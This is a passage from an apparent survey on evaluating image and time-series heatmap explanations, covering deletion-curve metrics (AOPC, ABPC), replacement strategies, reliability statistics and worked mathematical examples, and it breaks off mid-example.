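- four region sizes, from 25 to 5,000 regions per image
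- two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training

This gives 40 strategies. With each one, they ranked LRP, saliency (the plain gradient), integrated gradients, noise-averaged versions of the last two, Gradient × Input and random order. The strategies produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF.

The differences affected the top places too. For three of the methods, they give this example:

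| Filling and order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, MoRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Training image, LeRF | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, MoRF | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, LeRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Integrated gradients falls from first to last in the ranking if we change either what replaces a deleted region or the order of deletion, and returns to first if we change both.

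To find out which replacement strategies are reliable, Blücher and colleagues measured how well the network handles each one. Their score is the area under the perturbation curve when regions are deleted in random order, averaged over orders, so it doesn't depend on any heatmap. The curve tracks the probability of the originally predicted class, so the score lies between 0 and 1. They call this random baseline the *reference out-of-model-scope* score, or R-OMS.

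The filling had the largest effect on this score, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. Diffusion inpainting scored highest. Pixels from other training images did badly, even though they come from real photographs, because they don't match the rest of the picture. Simple fillings worked better with large regions, while inpainting worked better with small ones because it has less to generate.

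One of the two ResNets stayed confident when mean-coloured patches covered much of the image, and the other did not. Blücher and colleagues attribute this difference to the first network's training, which included heavily altered images. A person who judges a filling by how natural it looks would miss it.

They also tested a vision transformer, which can omit patches. Omission and diffusion inpainting gave similar reliability scores and similar activity inside the network. This agreement is good evidence for diffusion inpainting, because omission works differently and adds no artificial pixels.

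However, a high score can also mean that the deletion failed. If the replacement left every region unchanged, the curve would never fall and the score would be as high as possible. The score measures how much of the original prediction remains, which depends both on how much evidence the filling removes and on how much it disrupts the network in other ways.

### Why the area between the curves is more stable

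The random baseline also limits how clearly each order can separate heatmap methods. Let $A_M$, $A_L$ and $A_R$ be the areas under the MoRF, LeRF and random curves. A good heatmap has a small $A_M$ and a large $A_L$, so its leads over random order are $A_R - A_M$ and $A_L - A_R$. Since no area can be below 0 or above 1,

$$A_R - A_M \le A_R, \qquad A_L - A_R \le 1 - A_R$$

MoRF therefore has the most room to separate methods when the random area is large, and LeRF when it is small.

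Suppose the evidence sits in four of many small regions and the score can only be 1 or 0. With a gentle filling, the score stays at 1 until all four are deleted. Random deletion reaches the last of them after 80% of the image on average, so the area under the random curve is 0.8. A perfect heatmap can lower the MoRF area to almost 0, about 0.8 below random, but can raise the LeRF area only to 1, which is 0.2 above random. With a harsh filling, the score drops to 0 as soon as one of the four is deleted. The random area is then 0.2, so the heatmap's advantage over random is about 0.2 for MoRF and 0.8 for LeRF.

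The experiment showed the same pattern across the 40 strategies. Strategies with a larger random area produced wider gaps between the methods' curves under MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and narrower gaps under LeRF (−0.92). When the random area was very small, random order beat established heatmap methods under both MoRF and LeRF.

Adding the two leads cancels the baseline:

$$(A_R - A_M) + (A_L - A_R) = A_L - A_M$$

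In the earlier four-region example, the leads are 0.520 − 0.400 = 0.120 and 0.646 − 0.520 = 0.126, which add up to 0.246, the area between the curves. Blücher and colleagues call this area the *symmetric relevance gain*. It is the ABPC from the 2015 work on the AOPC, and they acknowledge that Samek and colleagues discussed a similar measure in an appendix. The first preprint of their paper seems to reverse the labels in the formula that defines the two one-sided measures. The formula marks a higher MoRF area as better, but a lower one is better, as the paper's opening figure indicates.

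With the ABPC, the 40 strategies gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the list. Scores also varied less across strategies. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for the ABPC, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF lead and 0.0128 for the LeRF lead.

This is a strong practical argument for measuring both directions, but only the experiment supports it. The cancellation of $A_R$ is not evidence, because any number in its place would cancel in the same way, and $A_M$ and $A_L$ can still depend on the filling. Agreement also doesn't show that a ranking is correct, because a test with a constant bias would also give consistent results.

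### The final ranking and the advantage of matching

For their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues divided the images into 25 regions and used the ResNet with standard training. They added three methods that work by deleting regions. One computes Shapley values, PredDiff measures the change when one region is deleted from the intact image, and ArchAttribute measures the change when one region is restored to an otherwise deleted image. They measured the ABPC with classical inpainting. As a check, they also measured the MoRF lead over random order with diffusion inpainting.

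| Method | ABPC, classical inpainting | MoRF lead, diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best filling | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Saliency, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

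LRP was the best of the methods that don't delete anything, and it needs only one backward pass through the network. Gradient × Input did badly partly because positive and negative pixel values cancel when averaged over a large region. With absolute values, its ABPC rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

Computing Shapley values also requires a rule for replacing deleted regions. The best rule in the ABPC comparison was classical inpainting, which the test also used. Computing the Shapley values with mean colour instead lowered the ABPC by 0.07. Blücher and colleagues tried all combinations of four fillings for the heatmap and the test, and matching fillings gave the best result or came within 0.002 of it. Researchers who match the two on purpose, as Saifullah and colleagues and Brioso and colleagues did, therefore give deletion-based methods an advantage.

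Blücher and colleagues found it reassuring that Shapley values beat LRP, 0.40 to 0.35, even with the worst mismatch between the filling used to compute them and the filling used in the test. The result is less clear when the test used diffusion inpainting, which matched none of the fillings used for Shapley values. LRP scored 0.21 in that test, between the best and worst versions of Shapley values.

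### Choosing settings to make a method win

Because many settings are defensible, a researcher can search for one that favours a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. On MNIST, they measured the area under the MoRF curve (lower is better) for LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP. LRP was the worst of the three when deleted regions were filled with uniform noise (25.19, against 20.23 for saliency) and the best when they were filled with blur (19.31, against 22.96 for saliency).

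They then searched through 18 combinations of settings, all common in published work: three step sizes, three fillings (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and heatmap values with or without normalisation. The search looked for settings that improved one method relative to the other two. On a set of small chest X-rays, it could make any of the three win:

| Method that the settings favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
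|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The settings that favoured LRP doubled its area but hurt its rivals more. A reader who saw only the row for those settings would have no reason to suspect that they favoured LRP.

On 100 ImageNet images, the manipulation could only narrow the gap, and saliency stayed ahead in every case. When the search was meant to favour KernelSHAP, for example, all three methods scored between 74.2 and 74.9.

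As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks. A method then has to do well across the settings, but someone still has to choose which settings to include, and each one adds computation. Across their four data sets, LRP had the best average rank (0.29, where 0 is best), followed by KernelSHAP (0.31) and saliency (0.41).

These averages are hard to reconcile with the individual results. Saliency had the worst average rank on ImageNet, yet it ranked first there under the standard settings and all three manipulated ones. If it did badly under many other settings, the search for settings that favored its rivals should have found one of those.

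Settings also matter when researchers make the heatmaps. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split five methods that delete regions and record the output, including RISE, LIME and SHAP, into three parts: how to divide the image, which regions to delete together, and the formula that turns the outputs into a heatmap. They recombined these parts into more than 300 versions and measured the ABPC on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks.

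The formula often mattered least, although methods are usually named after it. With a square grid and one value per region, four of the formulas scored between 14.5% and 15.9% on average. The RISE formula's score rose from 15.9% to 18.8% when the regions followed colour boundaries and had a smooth transition between them. With thousands of randomly chosen deletions per image, the same four formulas all scored between 24.0% and 25.8%.

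However, the formula matters a great deal when computation is limited. With only 50 random deletions per image, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8% and RISE scored 16.0%. Part of the benefit of smoothing may also come from the test, which deletes pixels one tenth of the image at a time and has to break ties arbitrarily when all pixels in a region have the same value. Still, comparing RISE and SHAP with their usual settings may really mean comparing two ways of dividing up the image.

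### Tiny adversarial changes instead of deletion

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, propose to avoid unfamiliar images by not deleting anything. They change every pixel value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people can't see. The direction of each change comes from the *fast gradient sign method*, a standard way of constructing adversarial examples:

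$$\delta_i = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{255}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The test then undoes the changes in order of heatmap value, from highest to lowest. As with insertion, a larger area under the rising curve is better.

They compared this test with deletion and insertion for 14 heatmap methods, using five networks on each of three data sets. As a check, they added a map of random values, which should rank last, and a simple edge detector, which should rank second to last. Their test ranked both correctly in all 15 cases. Deletion ranked the random map last in two cases and the edge detector second to last in three. Their test's curves were also much smoother, rising or staying level at 97% of steps, whereas the deletion curves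 moved in the expected direction at 65%. Its rankings agreed slightly better across the 15 cases (0.47) than those from insertion into a blurred image (0.43), the best of the older tests.

SmoothGrad came first with an average of 0.562, the plain gradient second with 0.544, and no other method scored above 0.496. The mathematics suggests why. For such small changes, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

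Undoing the change to pixel $i$ lowers the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the size of the gradient at that pixel. The best order is therefore roughly the order of gradient size, which is what a sensitivity heatmap contains. The test avoids unfamiliar images, but it measures how the score reacts to tiny changes rather than to the removal of evidence. In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs 3 and 0.5, these two measurements gave opposite results. Nieradzik and colleagues did not include LRP, but we expect their test to put it at a disadvantage for this reason.

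### A replacement that works for only one class

The same filling can affect classes differently. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five heatmap methods on two networks that classify time series, such as sensor recordings, using four standard data sets. They deleted up to half of each series and measured the ABPC, which they call the *degradation score*.

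On FordB, a two-class data set, heatmaps for one class scored well with several methods, while scores for the other class stayed close to zero. Baer and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to associate the replacement value with one of the classes. If so, replacing points with zero would support a prediction of that class, however well the heatmap had ranked them.

To expose such differences, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the adjusted score is

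$$\overline{\text{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2} \left| \overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0 \right|$$

where $\overline{\text{DS}}_0$ and $\overline{\text{DS}}_1$ are the averages for each class. If both classes have equally many series, this is simply the lower of the two. On a similar data set, FordA, a deletion-based heatmap method called feature occlusion had the highest average in the comparison for one of the networks, 0.205. The adjusted score was −0.001, so the heatmaps for one class scored about 0.41 and those for the other class scored nothing.

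This problem affects the ABPC as well as one-sided measures. If the filling never lowers the probability of a class, the MoRF and LeRF curves both stay high and the area between them is close to zero for any heatmap. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting scores by class and testing each series with several replacement values that push the prediction towards different classes. They also tried constants from −2 to 2 and found that the best value depended on the data set and the network.

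A low score for one class could still mean that its heatmaps really are worse. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) checked this using generated series of noise with a known pattern inserted, such as a pulse or a wave. The classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. The researchers could then compare the ABPC with how well each heatmap located the pattern.

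Heatmaps located the pattern better in the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight data sets, but the ABPC was higher for the other class in six. Across individual series, the correlation between localisation and the ABPC ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the data set and class.

It is unclear which measure is at fault. Under the location measure, a heatmap should cover the whole pattern, but a network might need only the pattern's start and end, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. The deletion test also removed as many points as the pattern contained, so in the four data sets where the classes differed in pattern length, it deleted 30 points from series of one class and 60 from series of the other.

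## Reliability studies: does the score agree across images and with other metrics

Psychologists who test intelligence or personality, like researchers who evaluate heatmaps, have no true score to compare their results with. They therefore first check whether a test is *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to be *valid*, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied this reasoning to the AOPC.

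### Images as raters

In their analogy, the neural network is the person who takes the tests, each heatmap method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers all of them. The AOPC, or any rival metric, is the scoring scheme. Tomsett and colleagues checked three kinds of reliability:

- *Inter-rater reliability*: do different images put the heatmap methods in the same order?
- *Inter-method reliability*: do the scores of different methods rise and fall on the same images?
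- *Internal consistency*: do different metrics agree about the heatmaps of one method?

For the first they used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between the images' rankings, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The other two use Spearman's rho, a correlation between ranks that is 1 if two lists of scores put the items in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

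Tomsett and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect. Human raters judge the same person, whereas each image is a different task for the heatmap methods. One method may be better on pictures of frogs and another on ships, in which case even a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image and have a low alpha. Alpha therefore measures how well a benchmark predicts the ranking on the next image. A low value is a reason to doubt the metric, but it doesn't prove it wrong.

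### One network, four heatmap methods

Tomsett and colleagues used one convolutional network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 86% of which the network classified correctly. They compared four heatmap methods: sensitivity, Gradient × Input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP that gives only positive values). They set the network's bias terms to zero, which makes Gradient × Input equivalent to LRP's epsilon rule. They used a Sobel edge detector as a baseline.

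They deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time, replacing them with either the mean colour or random colours. They also tested a second metric, which replaces single pixels separately and correlates each pixel's heatmap value with the resulting drop in score. This table gives alpha for the rankings:

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
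|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC (MoRF), 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC (MoRF), 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC (LeRF), 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC (LeRF), 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

There is no strict threshold, but researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here is 0.48, and even that overstates the AOPC's reliability, because the edge detector ranked near the bottom on most images, which made the rankings more alike. Without the edge detector, the same test gives 0.37 with the mean colour and 0.13 with random colours.

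The heatmaps and images were the same in both cases, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.13 must come from the test. Tomsett and colleagues suspect that random colours add noise. If so, averaging over several draws, as Samek and colleagues did, should recover part of the loss. But noise can't be the full explanation, because random colours raised alpha when the least relevant pixels were perturbed first. Tomsett and colleagues found this increase hard to explain.

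### A precise average with inconsistent rankings

The confidence intervals around the average AOPC scores were so narrow that they were barely visible in the plots. This is compatible with the low alphas, because an average can be very precise even when individual images disagree.

Suppose we test methods A and B on 10,000 images. A's AOPC is 0.10 higher than B's on 5,500 of them and 0.10 lower on the other 4,500, so A leads by 0.01 on average. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the standard error of the average is 0.10 / √10,000 = 0.001, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.012. A is clearly better on average, but it has only a 55% chance of beating B on a new image. The winner differs between two randomly chosen images with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, compared with 0.5 by chance, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.495/0.5 = 0.01. Testing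 more images would narrow the confidence interval but would not change the 55%.

With two methods and many images, alpha depends only on the share $p$ of images on which the better method wins:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2} = (2p-1)^2$$

An alpha of 0.65 then requires the better method to win on about 90% of images, an alpha of 0.48 about 85%, and an alpha of 0.13 about 68%. These percentages are only a rough guide because Tomsett and colleagues ranked four or five methods, but they show that the usual threshold is hard to reach.

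A developer choosing one heatmap method for a whole application can reasonably rely on the average score across images, but a doctor looking at the heatmap for one scan needs to know whether that heatmap is faithful, and the average is little help with that. Tomsett and colleagues make this distinction and argue that people often want to know about the individual heatmap. They also criticize earlier papers, including the one by Samek and colleagues, for reporting only averages and ignoring the large variation between images.

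### Why the two deletion orders reversed the ranking

The direction of deletion also changed the averages. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, Gradient × Input had the highest AOPC with the mean colour and DeepSHAP had the highest with random colours. When the least relevant were deleted first (LeRF), the order reversed under both replacement rules, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, DeepSHAP third and Gradient × Input last. With the mean colour, LRP's epsilon rule therefore ranked first or last for this network depending on the direction of deletion, and in LeRF order it did worse than the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

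Tomsett and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that heatmaps that look like edge drawings do well in LeRF order because they give low values to large areas of flat colour, and overwriting these areas with the mean colour removes little that the network uses. The same heatmaps do badly in MoRF order because painting all the pixels along an edge in one colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it. Random colours break up the edge more thoroughly, and they improved the MoRF scores of both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition.

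The second concerns negative values. With Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP, LeRF deletion first removes the pixels with negative values, which are evidence against the class, so the score should rise. But the network already gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99, which leaves almost no room for a rise. Both methods did worse than random order over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less. The limited room for a rise fits these results fairly well, but it can't explain why the methods did worse than random order. The reason may be the disturbance from the holes that Brocki and Chung saw in ordinary networks.

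The correlations between metrics need careful reading. These are Spearman's rho over all images, for each method's heatmaps after 100 deletions:

| Scores compared | Sensitivity | Gradient × Input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC (MoRF), mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
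| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC (MoRF) | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The value of 0.77 between MoRF and LeRF for DeepSHAP indicates strong disagreement, because a high AOPC is good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order. The images on which DeepSHAP did well by one measure tended to be those on which it did badly by the other. This is probably because the network's score collapses easily on some images, whichever pixels are deleted first, which raises both AOPC values.

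The same effect can inflate inter-method reliability. For MoRF, the average correlation between the scores of different heatmap methods was 0.47 to 0.67 without the edge detector, the highest of any metric in the study. Part of this probably reflects how fragile the network's score is on each image, which does not depend on the heatmaps.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task and don't claim that these numbers hold elsewhere. They present the results as an illustration that such metrics *can* be unreliable, and they recommend that anyone who uses a metric run the same checks on their own data and model.

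### Wider repeats of the test

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) ran the checks with many more heatmap methods and metrics, using 256 correctly classified images from each of eight collections, from MNIST to ImageNet. Most metrics again had a low alpha. Alpha was highest on the two simplest collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a metric that was fairly consistent on one collection was not always consistent on another. In their worked example for ImageNet, they kept every metric with an alpha of at least 0.3, less than half the customary threshold.

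They also counted how often one method beats another, which is easier to interpret than alpha. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an older method that needs much less computation, and the two had similar average results. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT won on most images. By the formula above, winning on 60% to 80% of images corresponds to an alpha between 0.04 and 0.36.

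They reached different conclusions from Tomsett and colleagues on two points. They found strong *negative* correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores. They define both scores as areas under a curve, where low is good for MoRF and high is good for LeRF, so a negative correlation means that the two directions agree. They conclude that the pair is largely redundant and that researchers can save time by computing only one. Some of the difference may be because they tracked logits, which can keep rising when counter-evidence disappears, whereas Tomsett and colleagues tracked probabilities that were mostly close to 1.

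On ImageNet, MoRF scores computed with mean-colour replacement correlated at 0.87 with those computed with blur and at 0.85 with those computed with random values. Gevaert and colleagues call these versions of the metric redundant as well.

The correlations don't fully support that advice. Each correlation was calculated over images for one heatmap method at a time, and the results were then averaged over methods. Suppose a new replacement rule raises method A's score by 0.1 on every image and doesn't change method B's scores. Each method's old and new scores then correlate perfectly, yet A may have overtaken B. A high correlation over images is therefore compatible with the 17 different MoRF rankings that Blücher and colleagues got from 40 replacement strategies.

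Some metrics that don't delete anything have a higher alpha. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, joined four photographs into a square, two of the target class and two of other classes, and measured how much of the heatmap fell on the right photographs. Their *precision* is the share of the positive values that lies on the target photographs. Their *recall* is the share of the relevance on the target photographs that is positive. For LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP and B-cos (a type of network with built-in heatmaps), alpha on ImageNet ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 with a ResNet-50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 with a VGG-11, depending on the metric.

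One of the control experiments by Fresz and colleagues shows that alpha can be high even when the scores don't reflect faithfulness. They made squares from two very similar breeds of mountain dog, expecting the network to hardly tell them apart and the scores to be close to random. Alpha fell to 0.24 for precision but was 0.98 for recall. B-cos heatmaps contain hardly any negative values, so nearly all their relevance on the target photographs is positive whatever the picture shows. The ranking was consistent because the methods differ in how often they give negative values, which is a fixed property of each method and not a sign of faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a heatmap with a single relevant pixel on the right photograph would get a perfect score.

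Heatmaps of a model's uncertainty, which mark the inputs that make a model unsure of its answer, have the same problems. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) deleted the highest-ranked features and measured the change in uncertainty. On a table of wine measurements with 11 features, the scores of different heatmap methods correlated at 0.82, the highest value of any metric they tried. On MNIST, the same metric had one of the lowest correlations. Saifullah and colleagues compared faithfulness metrics on models that read documents. One metric, which compares the summed heatmap values of random sets of regions with the drop in score when those regions are deleted, correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others.

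Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of heatmap methods to use several metrics and to look for the causes when the metrics disagree. Sarpong and Commey adopt this advice and also want papers to report the disagreements. Neither recommendation covers which metric to believe when two metrics favour different heatmaps.

### Faulty measurements or different questions

One answer is that some of the metrics must be wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) asks which metrics to trust and proposes to grade each metric $F$ by its *diagnosticity*:

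$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that $F$ scores explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) similarly tests metrics on decision trees, which are transparent enough to provide a correct explanation for comparison. Both approaches assume that there is a fact about which explanation is more faithful and that a metric can be wrong about it. If so, disagreement is measurement error, and researchers should repair or discard the faulty metrics.

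Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement would remain even if every metric were free of error. They prove that three accepted criteria (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*) can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error when the heatmap values are used to predict how much the score will change.

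The proof is a small example with four features, in which the intact input scores 20. Deleting feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The features interact, so the drop for a pair is not the sum of the two single drops. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 6 for features 3 and 4, 7 for features 2 and 3, and 5 for features 1 and 4. It is 0 when one feature or none remains. The table compares three heatmaps, using the top two features for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The proof doesn't cover the AOPC, but we can calculate it from the same scores by deleting all four features in the order each heatmap ranks them.

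| Heatmap values for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | AOPC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 | **13.2** |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 11.6 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** | 12.2 |

The first heatmap exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features are the worst pair to keep and the least damaging pair to delete. The AOPC ranks this heatmap first and comprehensiveness ranks it last, although both use the same kind of drop. The AOPC ranks it first because deleting feature 1 first causes a large early drop, and the AOPC counts early drops more often. These differences don't come from noise, unfamiliar inputs or a small sample, because every number is exact. The example also doesn't depend on an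 odd model, since deleting a feature never raises the score.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but the meaning of a heatmap is not specified. People can read it as a forecast of what each deletion will do, as a ranking, or as a selection of features that the prediction needs or that are enough to support it. Each criterion tests one of these readings. A reliability study can show how consistently a metric measures its own quantity, but not whether that quantity is the right one to measure. To decide that, Shanklin and colleagues say, we have to look at what the explanation is for.

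Their test case is credit, where lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, relative to a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the model's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

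Whether this is a good notice depends on its purpose. Splitting the effect avoids counting it twice, which makes sense for dividing responsibility, but a notice should also help people find errors and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues find that the setting supports using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but they don't resolve how to treat joint effects. So even a use with detailed legal rules settles only some of the choices.

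Each view seems right about some of the disagreements between perturbation curves. MoRF and LeRF deletion measure different things, so no repair will make them always agree. The noise from random colours is ordinary measurement error, and more draws will reduce it. The replacement rule is harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such a choice is part of what is being measured or of how it is measured. In the credit case, the law gives some grounds for choosing a reference, but someone asking why a network recognised a dog rarely has a comparable reason to prefer a grey patch to a blurred one.

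## Mathematical analysis: what the area measures and what limits it

Some of these disagreements follow from how the area is calculated, so they would remain even with a perfect replacement rule. The calculation is simplest when the score is *additive*, meaning that deleting region $i$ lowers the score by a fixed amount $w_i$, regardless of which other regions have already been deleted.

### The additive case

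In the earlier formula for individual drops, the drop at step $r$ counts $L-r+1$ times. For an additive score, that drop is $w_{(r)}$, the contribution of the region with rank $r$, so

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{r=1}^{L} (L-r+1)\, w_{(r)}$$

The AOPC is highest when the regions are ordered from largest contribution to smallest. Suppose a region with contribution 1 comes just before a region with contribution 3. Swapping them raises the sum by 3 − 1 = 2 and leaves every other term unchanged. We can repeat such swaps until the contributions are sorted, and each swap raises the AOPC. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) derives the same result for models that predict a quantity such as a house price.

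For an additive score, then, a heatmap that lists the true contributions gets the highest possible AOPC. But the true contributions depend on the replacement rule, so one linear classifier can have two different ideal heatmaps. For example, if the classifier has weights 2 and 4 and the pixel values are 3 and 0.5, replacing the first pixel with zero lowers the score by 6 and replacing the second lowers it by 2, so the first should rank higher. If the tester instead adds noise that averages −0.1 to the original values, the expected drops are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second should rank higher. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves more generally that, for a linear model with added noise, the best heatmaps are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which ignore the pixel values.

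Zhou and Shah (2022) call the AOPC *value-agnostic* in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* because it depends only on the order of the regions. A heatmap with values 0.98, 0.01 and 0.00 gets the same AOPC as one with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, although the first suggests that one region matters and the second that all three do. Three regions can be ordered in only six ways, so an image can produce at most six different scores. Shanklin and colleagues therefore describe the AOPC as a test of whether the ordering agrees with the model's behaviour under the chosen perturbations.

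### When regions interact

Neural networks are not additive, and the effect of deleting one region usually depends on what else is missing. Hama and colleagues deal with this by splitting the total drop into parts. Let $D_i$ be the drop from deleting region $i$ alone. Let $D_{ij}$ be the extra drop from deleting both $i$ and $j$, beyond $D_i + D_j$, and so on for larger sets. The extra drop for a pair appears only when the second member goes. If the test deletes all $n$ regions, their result, rewritten for the AOPC, is

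$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{u} \left(n+1-m(u)\right) D_u$$

where $u$ runs over all non-empty sets of regions and $m(u)$ is the step at which the last member of $u$ disappears.

If $D_{ij}$ is positive, the two regions can substitute for each other, so the score drops only once both are deleted, and a good order places them close together. If $D_{ij}$ is negative, deleting one region already causes much of the drop that deleting both would cause, so the other can come later in the order.

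As a result, deleting regions in order of average importance doesn't always give the highest AOPC. Suppose deleting regions 1, 2 and 3 alone lowers the score by 3, 2 and 1, and regions 1 and 2 overlap, with $D_{12} = -1.5$. Shapley values split the overlap equally and give 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Deleting in that order produces total drops of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, for an AOPC of 2.75. Deleting region 3 before region 2 produces 3, 4 and 4.5, for an AOPC of 2.875, because after region 1 is gone, deleting region 2 lowers the score by only 0.5, while deleting region 3 lowers it by 1. Hama and colleagues, who constructed this case, don't count it as an error in either measure. A Shapley value averages a region's effect over all deletion orders, while the curve shows its effect in a single order.

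Some interactions between features don't change which deletion order is best. In logistic regression, the probability is an increasing function of a sum with one term per feature. The function's curvature creates interactions of every order, but whatever lowers the sum most also lowers the probability most, so the same deletion order is best for both. Hama and colleagues prove that Shapley values and integrated gradients both find this deletion order.

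The same formula gives the random baseline. In a random order, the last member of a set of size $s$ disappears on average at step $s(n+1)/(s+1)$, so the expected AOPC is

$$\sum_u \frac{D_u}{|u|+1}$$

The random baseline is half the total drop for an additive score, but only a third if the whole drop comes from pairs of regions that can substitute for each other. The baseline therefore depends on how the network combines evidence, as well as on how it reacts to strange inputs.

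### Four small models with different limits

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how much this matters when researchers compare models. They define four models with four inputs that are each 1 if present and 0 if deleted:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$
$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$
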